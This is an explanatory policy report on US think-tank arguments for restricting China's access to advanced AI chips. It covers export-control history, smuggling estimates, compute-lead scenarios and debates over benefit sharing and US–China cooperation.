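# The US think-tank case for denying China advanced AI

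## Who argues for denial, and the 2022 chip controls they defend

Since October 2022 the United States has required companies to get a government licence before selling the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) chips to China. A loose group of analysts defends that policy and wants the government to keep China from getting advanced chips and the means of making them. They work at or come from five US research institutions: the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), the Institute for Progress and RAND. Others sometimes call them China hawks. They write in their own names, and some of their colleagues disagree with them.

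Their case rests on compute, the computing power that developers use to train, run and study AI systems. Most of it comes from specialised chips that carry out enormous numbers of calculations at once, and only a few companies can make them, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). A government can withhold chips far more easily than software or research papers, because chips are physical goods with few suppliers.

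Gregory Allen, the analyst most closely associated with the 2022 controls, illustrates AI's dependence on chips with Project Maven, an early AI programme at the US Defense Department. In CSIS's *Blocking China’s Access to AI Chips Matters to U.S. National Security*, he writes that the department's existing computers were inadequate for modern AI, so Maven had to build its own infrastructure. This took a significant share of Maven's budget, which eventually passed $250 million a year. He also quotes a 2018 report from Tsinghua University in Beijing: "No chip, no AI".

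An export control is a rule that requires a government licence to send listed goods or technology to a given country or buyer. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides whether to license chip exports. It also keeps the Entity List, a register of organisations that can receive controlled goods only under a licence.

Benefit sharing means deliberately spreading AI's gains abroad. A country can share resources such as chips, give access to finished AI systems, or share the money that AI earns. Most of these analysts have written about chip sales, which are ordinary commerce, and don't discuss benefit sharing by that name. Their arguments apply most directly to sharing resources, and extending them to access or money is an inference.

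### Allen's account of the October 2022 controls

The Biden administration announced the controls on October 7, 2022, and Allen explained their logic that month in CSIS's *Choking off China’s Access to the Future of AI*. In September the public had learned only that Nvidia and AMD, the leading US designers of AI chips, could no longer sell their best products to China. Critics said the ban would help China in the long run, because Chinese customers would shift their spending from Nvidia to Chinese chip designers, who had lacked the sales to catch up. Allen replied that this reasoning was sound for a ban on chips alone, but that the October rules contained four controls, each of which blocks a way around the one before.

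The first covers the chips themselves. According to Allen, a seller needs a licence if a chip both performs at least 300 trillion operations per second and exchanges data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Data centres train and run large AI models on many linked chips, so the second threshold covers chips suited to that work and excludes others, such as the powerful processors in game consoles. Officials told sellers to expect a "presumption of denial", which turned the licence requirement into a ban in practice.

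This alone would not have solved the problem the critics raised. One brokerage estimated that Nvidia had 95 percent of AI chip sales in China, and Nvidia owed part of that dominance to CUDA, the software its customers use to build their programs. A ban gave those customers a strong reason to develop an alternative together.

The second control therefore targets Chinese chip design. Engineers use electronic design automation software to lay out the billions of transistors on a modern chip, and the three firms that lead that market have most of their staff in the United States. A Chinese designer could still pirate the software or use copies it already had, but it would then need a factory to make the chip. The administration therefore invoked the foreign direct product rule, which extends US export controls to goods that foreign companies make with US technology. Every advanced chip factory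 depends on US equipment, so a factory in Taiwan that accepted a Chinese order for high-end AI chips would risk losing its own supplies.

That still left China able to make chips at home with older software and machines. The third control restricts chipmaking equipment, including tools for making advanced memory chips and tools for making logic chips (the kind that do the calculating) at 16 nanometres or below. A smaller number means a more advanced process. Factories need the equipment makers' engineers on site for repairs and advice, so without them, even machines China already owned might stop running. SMIC, China's most advanced maker of logic chips, had reached mass production at 14 nanometres only that year, eight years after Intel. Allen read the rule as an attempt to shut down that production line. Earlier US policy had tried to keep China two generations behind, but this rule tried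 to reduce the capability it already had.

China's last option was to build the machines itself, and the fourth control blocks exports of the US components it would need. Allen considered this the most durable US advantage because Chinese firms would have to replicate seven decades of industrial work.

Trade figures partly support the third link in this chain. US exports of chipmaking equipment to China grew from $1.4 billion in 2014 to $6.8 billion in 2021, then fell to $4.2 billion by 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). But these figures omit sales through third countries, and Allen himself noted that before the rules took effect, Chinese firms had bought far more equipment than they needed. The drop in exports therefore doesn't show how badly China's factories lacked tools.

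Allen justifies controls on the whole country, rather than just its military, by citing military-civil fusion, China's policy of making civilian technology available to its armed forces. The Obama administration tried the narrower approach in 2015, when it stopped Intel from selling its high-end Xeon processors to Chinese military supercomputer centres. One of these centres, the National University of Defense Technology, obtained the banned chips through shell companies and kept building leading supercomputers with them. In his later CSIS essay, Allen also cites CSET researchers who reviewed 21,088 Chinese military procurement contracts from April to November 2020 and found that every purchase of AI chips specified a US product. The contracts are good evidence that the Chinese military wanted US chips and expected to get them, but they do not measure how much military capability the chips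 added.

Allen's most quoted phrase, "strangling with an intent to kill", described what the administration was doing to large parts of China's technology industry. He nevertheless approved of the policy, calling it an "astutely targeted step forward" for US security and technology leadership. He saw no contradiction because the targets were few. The controls aimed to preserve US power over the chip supply chain, not to push China into recession, as that year's sanctions had tried to do with Russia. He also wrote that the controls did not amount to "decoupling", the general separation of the two economies, though he added "(yet)".

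He attached six reservations to that verdict:

- The controls did not cover Chinese-owned companies outside China. Allen imagined Chinese cloud firms ordering 10 percent more chips than they needed at dozens of foreign data centres and smuggling the surplus home.
- The Entity List moved too slowly. The chip designer Cambricon was not yet on it, although its customers included suppliers of the Chinese military's supercomputers, and a firm can set up a new shell company within days or weeks.
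- China would not give up, and might seek leverage in older kinds of chips. Its share of world chipmaking capacity had already risen from 9 percent in 2011 to 16 percent in 2021.
- The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, was funding open-source chip technology that might offer China a way around the controls.
- The United States had consulted its allies but acted alone, and it needed Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan.
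- BIS had a much harder job and little new money for it. Allen called this perhaps the most important gap.

In March 2023 two allies, the Netherlands and Japan, partly followed the US by announcing their own controls on chipmaking equipment. By Allen's count, the three countries together accounted for nearly 90 percent of world sales of that equipment. Enforcement was less successful. The Congressional Research Service records complaints that BIS was slow to list Chinese firms, and notes that BIS's slow rule-making can warn buyers in time to stockpile. In May 2025 BIS concluded that Huawei had developed its Ascend AI chips in violation of US controls.

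### The analysts and their institutions

Allen has moved between think tanks and government. He was an adjunct fellow at CNAS before he joined the Defense Department's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (CNAS, *Gregory C. Allen to Serve as Chief of Strategy and Communications*, 2019), where he became director of strategy and policy. CSIS (2022) announced his arrival at CSIS in April 2022, six months before the chip controls. A SEMICON Taiwan speaker biography now lists him as founder and chief executive of Decision Tree Research, an independent firm. He has testified to Congress several times, including in 2025. CSIS takes no institutional positions on policy, so the verdict on the 2022 controls is Allen's own.

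Saif Khan did much of the groundwork at CSET in 2020 and 2021, when he and his co-authors mapped the semiconductor supply chain and identified its chokepoints, the steps that a few firms in the United States or allied countries dominate. He then joined the Biden administration's National Security Council staff. The idea of acting on several chokepoints at once, which Allen explained to a wider public, had thus been under study in Washington for some years.

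Tim Fist works on emerging technology at the Institute for Progress, a science and innovation policy think tank, and was previously a fellow at CNAS. He and his colleagues have estimated how much computing power China would gain from chip sales. CNAS analysts, including Janet Egan, have written a good deal about enforcement, especially chip smuggling and hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are features built into a chip that let someone check or limit its location or use.

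Lennart Heim is the hardest of the group to call a hawk. He led the compute team at RAND's Center on AI, Security, and Technology until recently and now works independently, still advising governments and AI companies. His best-known research treats compute as a general tool for governing AI, because regulators can detect and count chips and deny them to particular users, and very few producers make them. That project is broader than denying chips to one country, although both rely on the same facts about the supply chain. He has also warned that governing compute could create new risks to society.

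### The rules since 2022

Nvidia soon got around the first thresholds by making versions of its chips for China, the A800 and H800, whose links ran at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 600. The ban covered only chips that met both of the conditions Allen described, so the slower links were enough to escape it. The Chinese developer DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model. In October 2023 BIS extended the controls to such chips. It also began to require licences worldwide for certain uses on behalf of companies headquartered in China, which partly closed the first of Allen's gaps.

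Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had fewer processing cores but kept fast memory, which suits it to running AI models. In spring 2025 the Trump administration required a licence to export the chip, and in August it approved sales on the condition that the US government receive 15 percent of the proceeds. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that the Constitution forbids export taxes and that a federal statute bars BIS from charging fees for licences. Some former officials objected that the government was trading a national security decision for revenue or trade concessions.

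A larger change came in December 2025, when President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25 percent of the proceeds going to the United States. In January 2026 BIS issued a rule under which it reviews applications for the H200 and similar chips case by case, subject to security and supply requirements, ABC News reports. The H200 far exceeds both 2022 thresholds. Allen had expected the government to hold those thresholds constant, so that China would fall further behind as the rest of the world advanced. The government abandoned that plan with the January rule.

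In November 2026 the US tightened its controls again. Chinese companies had been using US chips remotely in data centres abroad, and BIS (2026) said its new rule would stop them from getting around the existing restrictions this way. The rule took effect on November 19, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes its terms. A seller needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days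 to obtain a licence. The rule also adds licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because buyers there might pass them on. It formally withdraws most of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a Biden-era plan for worldwide licensing that the Trump administration had declined to enforce.

Congress may now write parts of this into law. In July 2026 Senator Jim Banks secured a place for his AI OVERWATCH Act in the Senate's annual defence bill (WBIW, *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). Beijing denounced the wider move to add three China measures to the bill, calling it a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). Some of the momentum came from events rather than the analysts' arguments. In November lawmakers and advocates said that passage had become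 more likely after news of a relationship between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a suspected Chinese intelligence agent (Reuters in Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access*, 2026). On December 3 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for the first time (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026).

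The three bills cover many of the same issues that Allen covered in 2022. According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), the AI Overwatch Act would ban sales to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. It would also address remote use and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for exported advanced AI chips. The MATCH Act would restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking equipment from the Dutch firm ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, and give allied governments 150 days to align their own controls. As of December 4, none of the bills had become law, and Nvidia had already stopped selling the H200s it was licensed to sell.

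## The argument that chip sales would give China too much computing power

These analysts' main objection to chip sales is that China's military would benefit no matter who bought the chips, and that large enough sales would erase most of the US lead in compute even if the chips were a generation old. The analysts write about sales, but their objection would also apply to donating chips as a form of benefit sharing, because a donated chip would add as much compute as a sold one.

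### Civilian buyers and the Chinese military

In the 2015 Intel case, shell companies supplied banned processors to a military supercomputer centre. Allen wrote for CSIS in 2022 that the Biden administration had since abandoned the attempt to allow sales of the best chips to China's civilian firms but not to its military.

The January 2026 rule on H200 sales requires exporters to certify that military-linked and blacklisted organisations will not get access to the chips. In CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), Janet Egan and James Sanders argue that this requirement is nearly impossible to enforce. Once the chips are in China, a buyer can pass them on or rent them out over the cloud. The rule relies on companies like Alibaba to screen and report remote users, although Chinese law requires companies to assist the military and security services. Location checks could catch some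 diverted chips, but they wouldn't show who was using a chip remotely. Egan and Sanders also cite a CSET finding that nearly three-quarters of the organisations that won more than one AI contract from the Chinese military were civilian firms that reported no state ownership. A blacklist of state arms makers would miss most of these organisations.

In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, CSET's McFaul and Bresnick looked for more direct evidence in thousands of procurement documents that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) published over three years. Some request US chips. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen Nvidia H100s for research on electromagnetic and infrared modelling, and a July 2024 tender for supercomputer time required the supplier to offer Nvidia V100 or A100 chips. Writing earlier for CSIS, Allen cited a *Wall Street Journal*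 review that found China's top nuclear weapons institute had repeatedly bought US graphics chips.

In other documents, units requested Chinese AI models, many of them trained on US chips. One unit wanted a DeepSeek model for translation, flight-path analysis and image comparison. Others wanted DeepSeek for controlling groups of unmanned vehicles, for propaganda, and for a cyber training range with "intelligent attack" functions.

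Nvidia's Jensen Huang has said that the PLA can't rely on US chips and doesn't need them. The tender documents show that some units want them anyway. But a tender doesn't show that the chips were delivered, and many of the documents require domestic technology. McFaul and Bresnick acknowledge that they can't assess how much the PLA uses US chips.

Limits on large sales would do little to stop purchases as small as sixteen chips. The research group C4ADS (2026) found that Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026. But limits on large sales could slow the companies whose models the PLA uses, because the total supply of compute matters to them.

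### Heim's argument about total compute

Lennart Heim argued in RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) that a country's total computing power matters more than its best single model. He expected Chinese models to match American ones that year despite the controls, and he explained how by comparing compute to factory equipment. A country with few production lines can still make one flagship product, but it can't make many products, experiment widely or spread its costs over large volumes. Likewise, China can concentrate its chips on training one strong model but then lack enough chips to run it for many users.

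Heim suggests thinking of AI systems as virtual employees. The number a country can put to work depends on its compute, and he estimated that the United States had roughly ten times as much as China. The chart in his article shows a smaller lead of about 6.4 to 1, with 77 percent for the United States and 12 percent for China.

Export controls explain only part of this gap, because Chinese companies also spend less. A Brookings commentary notes that Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while four US companies together plan to spend $650 billion in 2026. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* tentatively estimates that the controls make compute about 60 percent more expensive for Chinese companies, and cites reports that they spent about a quarter as much on AI chips as US companies in 2025. These figures imply that US companies got about 6.4 times as much new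 compute. Without the price difference, the lead would still be 4 to 1, although Chinese companies might have spent more if they could have bought better chips.

### The Institute for Progress scenarios

Two papers from the Institute for Progress estimate how far chip sales would reduce the US lead. *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (Adamson, Khan and colleagues, October 2025) examines the B30A, a reported cut-down version of Nvidia's flagship B300. It would have half the B300's performance at about half the price. Data centres link thousands of chips, so a Chinese developer could match a US one by buying twice as many. Adamson and colleagues estimate this would cost only about 20 percent more, mainly because of extra networking equipment.

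They count only chips produced in 2026 and measure compute in B300-equivalents. From the growth of Nvidia's installed base, they forecast that Nvidia would produce the equivalent of 4.34 million B300s. Nvidia uses about 63 percent of the advanced packaging capacity that US chip designers depend on, so they divide by 0.63 to get 6.89 million for all US companies. For China, they average two forecasts of Huawei's output and add 50 percent for other firms, which gives 167,000. They assume that US customers get three-quarters of the US chips that don't go to China, and that other countries get the rest.

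With no exports and no smuggling, US customers would therefore get 5.17 million B300-equivalents, or 31 times China's 167,000. The other results depend on how much China buys and on whether supply is elastic, meaning that manufacturers would make extra chips for China rather than divert chips from other customers.

| Scenario | What China gets from US companies | US lead, elastic supply | US lead, inelastic supply |
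|---|---|---|---|
| No exports or smuggling | Nothing | 31 to 1 | 31 to 1 |
| No exports, some smuggling | 4% of all US chips | 11.7 to 1 | 11.2 to 1 |
| "Conservative" exports | 26% of Nvidia's planned output | 4.0 to 1 | 3.3 to 1 |
| "Baseline" exports | 45% of Nvidia's planned output | 2.4 to 1 | 1.7 to 1 |
| "Aggressive" exports | 45% of all US chips | 1.6 to 1 | China ahead, 1.1 to 1 |

The conservative case works as follows. Before the 2022 controls, Nvidia earned 26 percent of its revenue in China, so Adamson and colleagues assume that China buys that share of Nvidia's planned output:

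- China buys 0.26 × 4.34 million = 1.13 million B300-equivalents.
- With its own 167,000, it has 1.30 million.
- The United States still has 5.17 million, and 5.17 ÷ 1.30 = 4.0.

If supply can't grow to meet the extra demand, the 1.13 million come out of everyone else's share. US customers then get three-quarters of the remaining 5.76 million, or 4.32 million, and the US lead falls to 3.3 to 1.

The 4-to-1 figure is the mildest result with legal exports. The baseline case assumes that China stockpiles chips as aggressively as it stockpiled chipmaking equipment in 2024. In the aggressive case with elastic supply, China gets 31 percent of planned US output according to the paper's text, but 45 percent according to its table. Only the 45 percent figure produces the 1.6-to-1 result.

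These ratios all cover only one year's new chips. Adamson and colleagues put the US lead in total AI supercomputing capacity at about five to one, so a single year at 31 to 1 would widen the overall gap much less than that figure implies. The ratio is also very sensitive to China's output because that output is small. If Chinese factories produced twice as much as forecast, the ratio would fall by half even with no chip exports to China.

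In November 2025 the Trump administration decided not to allow Blackwell exports, and the debate turned to the older H200. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (Khan, Burga and colleagues, 2025) uses the same forecast of chip production but measures compute differently, so its starting estimate of the US lead is different, at between 21:1 and 49:1 with no exports or smuggling.

Chips calculate faster but less accurately when they use fewer bits for each number. The October paper used total processing performance, the measure in the US export rules, which multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits. Khan and colleagues thought this could mislead when comparing chip generations, because Blackwell chips can do 4-bit arithmetic and the H200 can't. The lead is 21 to 1 if developers use 8-bit arithmetic, but it rises to 49 to 1 if they make full use of 4-bit arithmetic, because each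 B300 then counts three times as much. At the time, no leading developer was known to train large models in a way that gained this extra speed.

Unrestricted H200 sales would cut the lead to between 1.3 and 4.0 to 1 with 8-bit arithmetic, or between 2.1 and 6.7 to 1 with 4-bit arithmetic. (The paper's summary puts the lowest figure at 1.2.) The lead would be somewhat larger than with B30A sales because H200s provide less compute for the same money. An H200 training cluster costs about 50 percent more than an equally powerful B300 cluster.

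Nvidia advertised a much bigger difference, with Blackwell systems running AI models 30 times as fast as the H200. Khan and colleagues divide this by 2 for the use of 4-bit arithmetic, by 3.5 for better networking and by 2.5 for price, which leaves only a 1.7-fold advantage. The networking adjustment is the most doubtful, since it assumes that China could link H200s in larger groups than Nvidia now supports. Industry experts told them that without this adjustment, Blackwell would be 2.5 to 5 times as cost-effective for running typical large models.

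### The cap on H200 sales

The H200 rule allows China to buy no more than half as many of each chip as US customers have bought, a limit that the Institute for Progress scenarios did not include. In the CNAS analysis, Egan and Sanders estimate that Nvidia had sold two million H200s, about 85 percent to US customers, so China could buy 850,000. Including a comparable AMD chip, the total is equivalent to almost 900,000 H200s. This is more than twice what they expected Chinese factories to produce in 2026, and nearly as much compute as OpenAI was using worldwide at the end of 2025.

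The figure of 890,000 H200s is less striking when compared with US production. An H200 has about 26 percent of the processing performance of a B300, so 890,000 of them equal roughly 235,000 B300s. Adding these to China's own 167,000 in the October paper's calculation would leave a US lead of about 13 to 1, much larger than the 4 to 1 lead in the conservative export case. CNAS also concedes that the lead would widen if US compute kept tripling each year and exports stayed fixed.

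Egan and Sanders worry that exports will grow. The administration can change the rule or approve sales above the cap, and chipmakers will push for permission to sell better chips. If the administration licensed every type of chip that the rule makes eligible, China could buy the equivalent of 2.3 million H200s, which would bring the US lead below 7 to 1.

They also doubt that exporters can honestly certify that sales to China won't reduce US supply. The H200 uses the same TSMC manufacturing process and advanced packaging as Blackwell chips, and TSMC's chief executive had said that advanced capacity was "about three times short" of demand. The shortage makes the inelastic-supply versions of the scenarios more plausible. But China may not buy all it can. Its customs authorities reportedly told agents that H200s could not enter the country, and officials told companies to buy them only when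 necessary.

### Smuggling

The effect of legal sales depends on how many chips China already gets illegally. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a median of about 140,000, according to CNAS's June 2025 announcement of their working paper. For the paper, CNAS (2025), they searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The listings implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, but Grunewald and Fist warned that these data were patchy and probably unreliable.

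In *Diversion and resale* (2026), Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, extends the estimate through 2025 using two methods. It first added up alleged cases of chips leaving legitimate supply chains, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, a unit that counts chips by their performance relative to an H100. It then adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling, assuming that investigators and journalists had found about a quarter of the trade. This gave a median of 530,000. The second method multiplied the number of sellers in China by the volume each one handled, and gave 700,000. The combined estimate has a median of 660,000, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That median would be about a third of China's total AI compute.

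The range may not fully capture the estimate's uncertainty. Two cases account for about nine-tenths of the documented total, one involving employees of the server maker Supermicro and the other the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed. Most of the allegations have yet to be proved in court. The calculation based on sellers also borrows heavily from Grunewald and Fist's model, so its broad agreement with their result is not independent confirmation. Trade records provide a separate check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

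Smuggling on this scale supports the analysts' view that China can get around conditions on who uses a chip. But it also makes 31 to 1 an unrealistic starting point. The October paper's smuggling scenario begins at about 12 to 1 and includes 276,000 B300-equivalents of smuggled chips, slightly more than the H200 cap would allow China to buy legally. Legal sales might replace some of the smuggling. Epoch AI notes that demand for smuggled chips appeared to fall when the United States lifted its H20 restrictions in July 2025.

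### How far Chinese models trail

The controls have not stopped Chinese companies from building strong models. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took models that anyone can download and measured how long before a publicly available proprietary model had first reached the same score on a common index. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. It had been 64 days behind when Moonshot released it for download in November, compared with 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 at its release. US companies may have had better models that they had not released.

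Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* uses a similar comparison to argue against the controls. It says the gap between the best US and Chinese models shrank from 12–14 months to two or three while the United States was tightening its restrictions. This counts against one benefit that Adamson and colleagues expect from a compute lead, a growing advantage in model quality. It doesn't contradict Heim, who expected Chinese models to catch up and thought the difference would show in how widely each country could use AI.

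Heim had predicted that a shortage of compute would limit China's ability to provide AI services abroad. In April 2026, four of the six most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many different models, were Chinese. But companies elsewhere can run open-weight models on their own chips, so the ranking doesn't show that China had enough compute to serve those users itself.

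### Whether the case depends on superintelligence

Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (February 2026) argues that strict controls make sense only if superintelligence, AI that substantially surpasses people at all cognitive tasks, is close. Delaying China by a few years might then let US companies build it first and give the United States a permanent advantage. The commentary considered imminent superintelligence unlikely because AI scaling seemed to have "hit a wall" and the leading models had become hard to tell apart. If superintelligence is not close, strict controls would shut US companies out of the top end of the world's largest chip market for little gain.

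Later measurements contradict the claim that progress had levelled off. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tracks the length of the tasks that leading models can complete, measured by how long they take people. In its original results, this length doubled every four months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated the measurements with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

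AI also seems to be speeding up its own development. Earlier in November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined this at one leading company. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's help with research probably explained most of the speedup. Outsiders can't fully check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

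None of this shows that superintelligence is near. Models do worse when success is hard to check automatically. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful. Epoch AI found a clear acceleration on several measures, but cautioned that it might not extend to tasks that are hard to check.

Still, if timing decides the question, as the Brookings commentary holds, the case for strict controls is stronger now than it was in February. Khan and colleagues suggested that once AI systems speed up AI research, a lead in the compute available to run them could become the key to a larger lead in capabilities. The military argument doesn't depend on superintelligence. The PLA units in McFaul and Bresnick's documents asked for help with translation, image comparison and controlling unmanned vehicles.

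## The argument that sharing would not change China's conduct

Someone who accepts that chips would make China stronger could still support sharing them if, in return, China raced less, agreed to limits on dangerous AI or stayed dependent on US technology. Gregory Allen told the Senate in December 2025 that no US policy would keep China dependent on US technology. Other defenders of the controls doubt that China would keep an agreement on AI safety.

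### Why sharing might calm a race

A state that expects the winner of an AI race to take everything has good reason to take risks to avoid losing. In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) suggest that a leading state could weaken this incentive by promising others a share of its profits and technology. Other states would then have less to lose by falling behind, and might do better to cut their own AI investment and accept a share than to gamble on winning. The leader could also offer access only to countries that follow agreed safety rules. Dennis and colleagues compare this to Atoms for Peace, the 1950s US programme that promoted civilian nuclear technology while trying to contain the danger from nuclear weapons.

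Lennart Heim is one of the report's eight authors, though not one of the three primary ones. Heim and his co-authors don't propose giving chips to China. They count both China and the United States as leading AI states, and their argument about races concerns what leading states could offer other states, so applying it to a US offer to China is an inference. They are more cautious about sharing with rivals. They write that the United States might consider "restricted and conditional" sharing if it became extremely dominant in AI, to reassure competitors that their basic economic and security interests were safe, but that this would be politically harder and riskier for security.

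Goldstein and Salib (2025) go much further in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, proposing to merge a leading lab from each country. They think an AI race could lead to war before either country wins the race, because a country that sees itself falling behind may attack while it still can. Disarmament wouldn't appeal to either country, since both would lose AI's benefits for medicine, science and growth. Copying a finished model costs almost nothing, so the two countries could stay level by sharing, but each could hand over an inferior model and keep a better one secret. Goldstein and Salib therefore want the joint lab to have enough talent, money and compute to remain the best in the world. The two countries would also split the compute for running its models roughly equally, since a model is of little use without chips to run it on.

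If the United States has ten times as much compute as China, as Heim estimated, it would give up 45 percent of its compute if the two countries pooled everything and split it equally. The trust problem would also remain, because either government could still build a better model in secret and the other would need some way of checking.

Sebastian Mallaby, a journalist and fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, suggests a smaller trade. He supported the chip controls in 2023 but argued in the *New York Times* in 2026 that they had failed. In an interview with The Wire China that May, he said criminals and terrorists misusing AI were a likelier threat than China itself. He wants both governments to review models before release and to stop companies from publishing the weights of powerful ones. Loosening the chip controls could be a "sweetener" for that deal, though he wouldn't drop them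 without a deal. He thinks the United States would lose little, because Chinese models trailed American ones by only six months despite the controls. Heim's argument about total compute counts against this, because more chips would let China run more AI even if its best models got no closer to American ones.

### How sharing can make a race worse

Dennis and colleagues warn that some kinds of sharing could intensify a race, citing work by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe. A state that is far behind may not race at all, because it would probably lose. If the leader shares technology with it, the gap narrows and its chance of winning rises, so racing may become worthwhile. Developers in a closer contest also feel more pressure to skip safety tests.

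To see why it matters what the leader shares, suppose, using invented numbers, that the lagging state values winning at 100 and losing at 0, and that racing subtracts 20 from its payoff.

- With a 10 percent chance of winning, the state can expect to gain 10 from racing. That is less than the cost, so it stays out.
- Shared chips raise its chance to 30 percent. It can now expect to gain 30, so it races.
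- The leader also promises it 50 if it doesn't win. Winning is now worth only 50 more than losing, and a 30 percent chance of 50 is worth 15. The state stays out again.
- The state comes to believe that there is only a 40 percent chance of the leader paying. The promise is then worth 20, so winning is worth 80 more than losing. A 30 percent chance of 80 is worth 24, and the state races.

Sharing money mainly lowers the stakes of a race, while sharing chips improves the trailing side's chance of winning. A promise to share money lowers the stakes only if the other side believes it. Dennis and colleagues expect recipients to be sceptical, since only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded the United Nations target for foreign aid in 2023. China also has reason to doubt American promises, because the United States blocked sales of the H20 chip to China and then allowed them again within a few months.

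### Whether China would keep its side

In the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren't Working*, Chris McGuire debates his colleague Mallaby. McGuire, who worked on the chip controls at the Biden administration's National Security Council, says that officials considered managing AI jointly with China but rejected the idea. They thought a lasting US lead was both achievable and much safer. They also doubted that China would cooperate in good faith, because it sees arms control as a tool the United States used to defeat the Soviet Union in the Cold War.

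McGuire also argues that the United States needn't make concessions to get cooperation that China already wants. No government wants an AI model in circulation that makes biological weapons easy to build. During the Cold War, the United States quietly cooperated with Moscow on locks that kept thieves from arming nuclear weapons, while the two competed on almost everything else. This argument is weaker where the two countries' interests differ. Mallaby points out that China might restrict a dangerous model at home but let companies release it abroad, where it would disrupt Western networks. China would need some other reason to stop such releases, and looser chip controls could provide one.

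Neither man has much direct evidence of what China would accept. Mallaby relies on about 30 conversations during an eight-day book tour, and his Chinese translator warned him that the Communist Party had little interest in anything but going faster. McGuire relies on his experience in an administration that decided not to make the offer. A separate Council on Foreign Relations commentary argues that China treats safety talks as a way to get the technology it needs to catch up. If so, an offer of chips might persuade China to negotiate without making it more likely to honor an agreement.

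### Allen's testimony on self-reliance

Allen (2025), in *China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, told a Senate subcommittee that nothing the United States could offer would persuade China to abandon self-reliance, its policy of replacing foreign chips and chipmaking tools with domestic ones. He argued that China's strategy does not depend mainly on what the United States does, as two common objections to the controls wrongly assume. These objections are that sales to China pay for US research and that blocking them drives China to invest in competitors.

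Much of his evidence comes from industries the United States left open. It put no export controls on the machines that make solar cells, yet China now dominates production of both the cells and the machines. In electric cars, Tesla made a major push into Chinese manufacturing in late 2018 and worked closely with local suppliers. According to a Chinese state newspaper, its Shanghai factory eventually bought more than 95 percent of its parts locally. Those suppliers now also sell to Tesla's competitors, and most of its early Chinese employees reportedly work for rival Chinese firms.

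These cases show that China can build a leading industry without export controls to provoke it, but not how quickly it would have built a chip industry without them. Allen himself cautions against drawing firm conclusions from such comparisons.

In 2019, when Huawei could still use the factories of Taiwan's TSMC, it launched an AI chip made with a 7-nanometre process, a year before Nvidia sold one. Access to TSMC had helped it become a competitor. The Chinese government had meanwhile ordered its agencies to remove all foreign technology within three years, and Huawei was preparing to supply the replacements. The first Trump administration cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020.

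Allen also cites Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), a Chinese maker of memory chips. In 2019 it began a campaign to remove US technology from its production, and more than 800 people at the company and its suppliers worked on it full time. No significant US controls applied to YMTC at the time, but Allen says it acted because it feared future ones. He describes the US action against the Chinese telecoms company ZTE in April 2018 as a turning point for Chinese leaders. The case gives some support to his critics, since the threat of controls drove YMTC's campaign. It also suggests that continued supplies were not enough to keep Chinese companies dependent once they had seen the United States cut off one of them.

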